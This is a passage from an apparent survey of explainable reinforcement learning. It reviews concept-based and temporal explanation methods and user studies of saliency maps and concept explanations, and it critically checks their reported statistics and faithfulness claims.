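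These networks are therefore a counterexample to the general claim that nobody can recover intended outcomes after training, at least if "outcome" means where the boxes will go. But they don't show that post-hoc explanation works in general, because all of these agents play one puzzle in which planning helps. A probe would find no plan in a network that reacts to the present frame without representing a future. Even when a probe can decode a plan, the plan shows what the agent is going to do, but not which rewards or risks led the agent to prefer it to another.

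### Concepts that extend over time

The concepts in the Sokoban studies already stretch the usual definition. Bush and colleagues argue that a function from states to values is too restrictive for agents, whose own actions shape what comes next. Their example is "this board will be solved within five moves". Whether that is true depends on the board, on what the agent has observed so far, and on the agent's weights θ:

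$$c = C(s_t,\ o_0, \dots, o_{t-1},\ \theta)$$

Whether a board "will be solved within five moves" depends on the agent, so the same board can be labelled "yes" for a strong agent and "no" for a weak one. Such concepts are informative about an agent but awkward to work with because, as with the Sokoban plans, labelling has to wait for later steps, and more training can make old labels wrong. If a concept layer learned this concept together with the policy, its training target would change with every update.

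Yau and colleagues suggest, but didn't try, another way to add time: keeping ordinary concepts and predicting when they will become true. Their map of future states could become a map of future concepts, so an explanation of a chess move might mention a knight that will be pinned later. The maps would also be much smaller, since there are far fewer concepts than chess positions.

Ruggeri and colleagues come close to this idea and add the timing. Yau and colleagues' maps add up discounted visits over the whole future, so with a γ of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit in two steps or a 90% chance of a visit in one step. Temporal Policy Decomposition gives a separate prediction for each future step h:

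$$O_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\big]$$

The user chooses the outcome o. If it is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of the event at step h. For the DoorKey agent at the locked door, with h = 0 for the current action, the predictions would be:

| | Toggle now | Turn left first |
|---|---|---|
| Door opens | h = 0 | h = 2 |
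| Agent reaches the goal | h = 4 | h = 6 |
| Action value | 0.891 | 0.867 |

The action values differ by 0.02, which gives a user very little information. The two rows above them show that turning left only delays everything by two steps.

The method works on any finished policy because it learns the predictions from experience without changing the agent. The prediction for step h comes from the prediction for step h − 1 at the next state. Ruggeri and colleagues emphasise that this avoids playing out a learned model of the environment, in which small errors add up. Errors can still pass from one prediction to the next, though. The explanation also has to stop at some step H. With rewards between −1 and 1, the part of the value beyond that step can be as large as γᴴ/(1 − γ), which is only 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and H = 50 but about 37 for γ = 0.99 and H = 100.

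Separate predictions for each step can't show which events occur together. Suppose a room has a red and a blue key, and a lock of each colour. One agent picks a key at random and takes it to the matching lock. Another picks both the key and the lock at random, so half the time they don't match. Both agents have a 50% chance of holding the red key at step 3 and a 50% chance of standing at the red lock at step 8. Only a concept that covers the whole sequence, such as "takes the key to the matching lock", distinguishes them. A user can define such a concept, but has to think of it first.

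How a concept changes during an episode can matter as much as its value at any one moment. Sun and colleagues tracked one of their discovered concepts, which they had matched to an enemy unit, through a StarCraft battle. The concept's activation fell as the enemy moved away, rose again when it came close, and dropped sharply when it died at step 64. The name "enemy 1" would not capture this pattern. "Enemy 1 is alive and near" fits better, though a single episode is weak evidence for either name.

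They also fixed concepts at "absent" or "present" during play. The unmodified agents won all of their games, but they won only one in ten with this concept fixed at "absent" and two in ten with it fixed at "present". Both results would be hard to explain if the agents only needed the concept to have one particular value. They make sense if the agents need it to change when the enemy comes closer, retreats or dies, though any fixed value may also put the network into states that never occurred in training. Copying the concept's values from another episode, so that it still rises and falls but at the wrong times, would help separate the two explanations.

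## Whether explanations help people: user studies

An explanation can describe an agent correctly and still not help the person who reads it, so researchers also test explanations on people. Many studies measure preference by having people choose between explanations or asking how helpful they found one. Others test whether people can predict the agent's next action, tell a good agent from a bad one, or play the game better themselves.

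People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The explanation "The agent toggles because the door is locked and it holds the key" may satisfy a DoorKey player without improving the player's predictions, since anyone who knows the rules already expects the toggle. Nearly everyone would predict "forward" in a corridor without help, so a prediction test is informative only where people's guesses differ. A beginner who learns from the explanation that the door needs a key will play better, but could have learned the same rule from a manual. Better play therefore shows that people learned about the game from an explanation, but not that the explanation gave the agent's reasons.

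### Saliency maps and non-experts

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people who were not AI experts. Each participant watched an agent play a simple real-time strategy game and saw either saliency maps, bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, both, or neither. The researchers scored how well each participant understood how the agent made decisions. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither.

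People in this study needed more than a saliency map to gain a clear advantage. Maps alone may still help, because a study with about 31 people per group will usually detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations or more but can easily miss a smaller one.

Tobias Huber, Katharina Weitz and colleagues combined saliency maps with summaries of play in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021). Participants watched clips of Pac-Man agents, with or without saliency maps. The clips showed either moments selected for their importance or moments selected without regard to it. Showing important moments significantly improved people's understanding of the agents. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that they helped people recognise what information an agent relied on.

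### Why the agent rejects another plan

A saliency map can't show a user why the agent didn't follow a different plan. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) explain this using the user's own concepts. They train a classifier for each concept and run the user's plan in a simulator. If an action fails, the explanation names a condition the action requires that was false at that moment. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, moving left fails because there is a skull on the left.

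Suppose a DoorKey user asks why the agent doesn't toggle the locked door before fetching the key. The method lists the concepts that are false at that moment, such as "holds the key", "the door is open" and "next to a wall". It then takes random walks from states along the two plans and tries to toggle in the states it reaches. If toggling works on a closed door away from a wall, the method rules out "the door is open" and "next to a wall" as requirements, leaving "holds the key".

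The correct answer can also be a combination of concepts. If a random walk unlocks the door, closes it and drops the key, toggling works without the key, so the requirement is "holds the key or the door is already unlocked". If the method rules out every concept on the list, it reports that the user's vocabulary is too small.

When the user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the explanation uses a lower bound on the cost of an action a whenever a set of concepts K is true:

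$$C_{abs}(K, a) = \min_{s\,:\,K \text{ true in } s} C(s,a)$$

An explanation might be that attacking costs at least 500 when there is a skull on the left. The method looks for a small set of concepts at each step so that the minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. However, it estimates each minimum from a sample of states, so "at least 500" is wrong if the sample misses a state where attacking costs less.

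### How confident the method is

Sreedharan and colleagues also estimate the probability that a concept really is a requirement. Let q be the current probability and p the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. Each time the action succeeds in a state where the concept is true, the probability becomes

$$q' = \frac{q}{q + p(1-q)}$$

If q is 0.5, one success raises the probability to 0.83 when the concept is true in 20% of states, but to only 0.51 when it is true in 95%, because the concept would probably have been true anyway. The full method also allows for classifier errors, so one contradictory state lowers a concept's probability without necessarily ruling it out.

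The method found the correct condition or cost in every test. But in Montezuma's Revenge, its confidence was only about 0.5 for three of the four correct conditions, because conditions such as "not on the rope" are true in most states. The method still chose them because it had eliminated every other candidate. A user who saw only the confidence score might reject a correct explanation. The confidence calculation also assumed that the concepts were independent, but many of the concepts people suggested for Sokoban overlapped.

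These explanations use the game's rules and costs to show why the user's plan is worse, so they would be the same for any agent in that game. A trained policy might avoid the skull for reasons unrelated to skulls, and these explanations would not reveal that.

### Checking the comparison with saliency maps

Sreedharan and colleagues first tested which explanations people preferred. When an action failed, 19 of 20 graduate students preferred the explanation that named the missing condition to a statement that the action couldn't be executed, which is unsurprising because the statement gave no reason. Another 20 students compared concept-based explanations of cost with a list of the exact cost of each step. The paper reports in one place that 16 preferred the concept-based explanations and in another that 14 did. In a two-sided test, the preference is statistically significant with 16 (p =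 0.01) but not with 14 (p = 0.12). The published p-value of 0.03 matches neither count.

The second experiment measured how people played a version of Sokoban in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing the box. If participants pushed too early, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group read which condition they had not met, and the other saw a saliency map that highlighted an area including the switch.

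| Explanation | People | Time to finish (seconds) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 23 | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 35.9 ± 9.7 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Both differences are statistically significant (published p-values are 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The researchers asked people to finish within three minutes, but the saliency group's interval is so wide that some of its members must have taken longer. A few very slow players may account for much of the threefold difference in time, so the difference in steps, about a third, is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

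The groups also received different information. The text stated the hidden rule, whereas the map showed only where to look, and the researchers described the map as showing what an AI agent would focus on. A sentence teaches a rule better than a highlighted area does, but this doesn't show that concepts help people understand the agent better. A group that saw no explanation would have shown whether the maps helped at all.

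### Matching a move to a sentence

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) set a stricter standard for concepts, which must come from human knowledge of the task, apply to many situations and relate to the goal. In chess, "king safety" qualifies, but "knight on A4" doesn't, because it has no stated connection to winning.

Their method learns a joint embedding, which places moves and sentences in the same space so that a move lies close to the sentence that describes it. One network turns the states before and after a move into a vector u. Another turns a sentence, such as "it blocks the opponent from a win", into a vector e of the same length. Training minimises

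$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\lVert u_i - e_i \rVert - y_i\big)^2$$

where y is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. If a move lies at (0.2, 0.9) and the matching sentence at (0.3, 0.9), their distance is 0.1 and the pair adds 0.01 to the sum. A wrong sentence at (0.8, 0.1) is exactly 1 away and adds nothing.

The method explains a new move by returning the nearest sentence from a fixed list, which has nine sentences for Connect 4 and 13 for Lunar Lander. The researchers used hand-written rules to label about 330,000 moves in each game, and also paired each move with several wrong sentences. The nearest sentence was correct about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander.

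The embedding doesn't use the agent's activations or action values, so it would return the same sentence for a person, a strong agent or a random one that made the same move. "Play column 4 because it blocks a win" can therefore correctly describe the move without being the agent's reason for it.

### The same concepts as extra rewards

Das and colleagues also use the sentences for reward shaping, which gives the agent extra rewards during training. In Connect 4, a move earns 1 if it takes the centre or makes three in a row, 5 if it blocks a win, and 10 if it wins. The researchers use the embedding to detect which moves qualify for these rewards, but they had to choose the amounts by trying different values.

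The agents trained with MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. In Connect 4, agents given the extra rewards needed about 200,000 fewer training steps than agents rewarded only for the result. Agents learned at a similar rate when their extra rewards came directly from the rules. This suggests that the benefit came from rewarding useful moves, and that the sentences weren't necessary.

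In Lunar Lander, the agents did about as well as agents trained with the game's usual reward function. The researchers had taken their concepts from that function, so the result shows that the embedding can reproduce it.

The concepts influence training through these rewards, since giving an agent points for blocking encourages it to learn to block. But the rewards don't show which concept led to a particular move.

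### Learning to play from an expert's explanations

Das and colleagues tested the explanations on beginners recruited online, 75 for Connect 4 and 105 for Lunar Lander, in groups of 15. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert play alongside one type of explanation, and then played three more. The researchers didn't tell them that the expert was a trained agent. Unlike the grandmaster study, these experiments had control groups.

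The table shows the average change in score, with standard deviations in brackets. The score is the average reward per action, calculated with the rewards used to train the agents.

| What people saw with the expert's moves | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.039 (0.222) | −0.051 (0.191) |
| The action | −0.041 (0.114) | −0.049 (0.136) |
| The action and the values of all actions | −0.104 (0.346) | −0.067 (0.211) |
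| Concepts from the rules | 0.256 (0.318) | |
| Concepts from the embedding | 0.215 (0.194) | −0.043 (0.192) |
| The same, filtered | | 0.034 (0.190) |
| The same, grouped over time | | 0.100 (0.154) |
| The same, filtered and grouped | | 0.156 (0.182) |

In Connect 4, people who saw concepts from the embedding improved by about 1.2 standard deviations more than those who saw no explanation. The paper reports this difference as significant, but its significance is borderline when calculated from the published means and standard deviations and corrected for multiple comparisons. The overall difference between the groups remains clear.

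The Connect 4 score also favours the concept groups, because players earn points for the same things the explanations describe. A player who learns to take the centre and make three in a row scores higher even without winning more games. Comparing how often people won would avoid this problem. The Lunar Lander score is fairer because it uses the game's usual reward.

The unfiltered explanations didn't help in Lunar Lander. Twelve of the 13 explanation sentences for this game give the same three reasons for an action: it moves the lander towards the centre, slows it down and reduces its tilt. The other sentence is for landing, so people read the same reasons at almost every step.

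Filtering keeps only the concepts that matter at that moment; for example, explanations mention sideways position only when the lander is too far from the centre. Grouping combines repeated steps into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. People who saw explanations with both changes improved by about 1.1 standard deviations more than people who saw no explanations. The concepts were the same as before, so the benefit came from choosing when to mention them and how many steps to cover.

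Participants in all groups mostly agreed that their play had improved, including those whose scores hadn't. All the groups that saw explanations also tended to think the explanations had helped them understand the game. Participants' opinions alone would not have shown the differences between the explanations.

### Training explanations to match human annotations

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, make agreement with people part of the agent's training. People first mark which patches of a game screen matter and which concepts they show, such as "ball" or "player". A separate network learns from these annotations and provides targets for new screens. The agent, called Concept-PPO, then trains on two losses at once:

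$$L = L_{RL} + \psi L_{expl}$$

The first rewards good play, and the second penalises the agent when its highlighted patches and concepts differ from the targets. The coefficient ψ sets the balance between the two. Concept-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO in five of six Atari games and slightly lower in Pong (20.2 compared with 20.6), though the researchers tested only five episodes per game.

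They then asked 30 people which objects matter when playing three of the games. The participants also watched videos of each method's explanations and chose the objects that the agent seemed to focus on. For each question, the researchers listed the objects that more than half the participants chose. They measured agreement as the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The values below for the two saliency methods are calculated from the published percentages.

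| Game | Gradient saliency | Blur saliency | Concept-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| BattleZone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Concept-PPO had a clear advantage in the two games with more complex screens, but in Pong, agreement with people was just as high for a simple gradient map. The procedure also favoured Concept-PPO, because the researchers showed participants the concepts it was trained to focus on, and the colour for each one, before they judged its explanations.

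More than 70% of participants preferred Concept-PPO in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80% did in BattleZone. They had to choose the explanation that best matched their own opinion and linked regions to predefined concepts. Saliency maps can't link regions to concepts, so these criteria put them at a disadvantage.

### Agreement with people and faithfulness

Ji and colleagues also argue that the explanations are faithful because the highlighted concepts determine the action. Their agent calculates its action scores as

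$$z(x) = \sum_c \gamma_c(x)\,\beta_c$$

where γ is the average weight of a concept over all patches of the screen x, and β is a fixed list of scores, one per action. They prove that lowering a concept's weight never brings the action probabilities closer to those that the concept alone would produce. This shows that the weights affect the action, but a weight labelled "ball" may still carry more information than whether there is a ball.

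In Pong, the strength of the highlighting almost certainly depends on where the objects are, if the agent works as the equations describe. Averaging over the screen removes the objects' positions, so an agent that gave the ball and the paddles fixed weights would act almost the same way whether the ball was above or below its paddle. The agent wins nearly every point, which it couldn't do with fixed weights.

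For example, suppose the scores for moving up and down are (4, 0) for "ball" and (0, 4) for "player". With weights of 0.6 for the ball and 0.4 for the player, the total scores are 2.4 and 1.6, so the agent moves up. With the weights reversed, it moves down. In both cases the picture highlights the ball and the paddle in the right colours, and people would probably judge it correct. But the action depends on a small difference in weights that the names don't explain, which is a form of leakage, as when the "door open" value also contained the key's position.

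Agreement between an agent's explanations and people's judgments is therefore evidence that the agent learned to produce the pictures it was trained to produce, but weak evidence about why it acts as it does. In the survey, 96% of participants thought the ball was important in Pong, while 57% thought the opponent was. An agent that relied mainly on the opponent's paddle would seem more sensible to them if its explanation emphasised the ball. Holding the opponent still, as researchers did with other Pong agents, would better test whether the explanation is faithful.

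### Concepts as decision support for people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger studies, with 705 participants after exclusions. The studies used classifiers rather than agents, so a mistake affected only one answer. They are still relevant because they tested whether people notice and correct wrong concept values.

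In one study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, and the model's label was correct for eight of them. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
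| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people did better with concepts than with no help. They also did two to four percentage points better than with the label alone, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Concepts did help when the model misclassified an email. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

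About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above that of the group that saw only labels. The people who used the feature may have been more motivated, although excluding non-users made no such difference for emails. People changed 33% of the wrong concept values for birds and 22% for emails, so most errors remained. A test that corrects an agent's concepts automatically will therefore overestimate how much human corrections would help.

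The groups that received help reported similar overall trust in the model, even when their accuracy differed. In both studies, people who had changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to think the model could outperform a novice, although in the bird study they were more accurate than that group. Seeing the model's mistakes may have made them more sceptical, which is reasonable when one label in five is wrong.

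Bogani and colleagues criticise the State2Explanation study for having only 15 people per group, and point out that it tested whether explanations teach people to play, not whether they help people make decisions. They also describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which people could change concepts while using a model for Blackjack. That study found some evidence of a benefit, mainly when the model was less accurate, but it had only 13 people per group and no comparison group that played without help.

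### Measuring interpretability without participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose using a computer to measure how readable a policy is. Their measures are proxies for simulatability, a person's ability to work out the action by following the policy's rule. The time the policy takes to choose an action represents the effort of working out one decision, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole rule.

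The researchers first rewrite each policy as a plain Python program that carries out every operation in sequence, so that different kinds of policy can be compared. Without this step, policies of the same kind scored almost the same even when their sizes differed greatly, because optimised software hid the extra calculations.

The two measures can rank policies differently. In Lunar Lander, a linear policy with eight inputs and four actions needs 32 multiplications per decision but fits on a few lines. A decision tree with six full levels has 63 comparisons, only six of which apply to any one state, so it is quicker to follow for one decision but longer to read in full. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies from trained agents and likewise found that trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by time, but that small networks could beat trees when measured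 by size.

The researchers support these measures by comparing them with results from earlier user studies, such as the finding that people understand decision trees more easily than equations. They didn't test the new rankings on people. The measures also don't account for what the inputs mean, so replacing the name "ball_height" with "x7" would improve a program's score by making it smaller, even though the program would be harder to understand.

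The time measure covers only one decision, although a person supervising an agent may have to follow hundreds. Adding up the time over an episode can be misleading, because a pole-balancing policy that drops the pole at once has a very short episode and therefore a low total. The computer measures are useful for narrowing down thousands of policies, but testing simulatability directly would mean giving people the programs and asking them to predict the next action.
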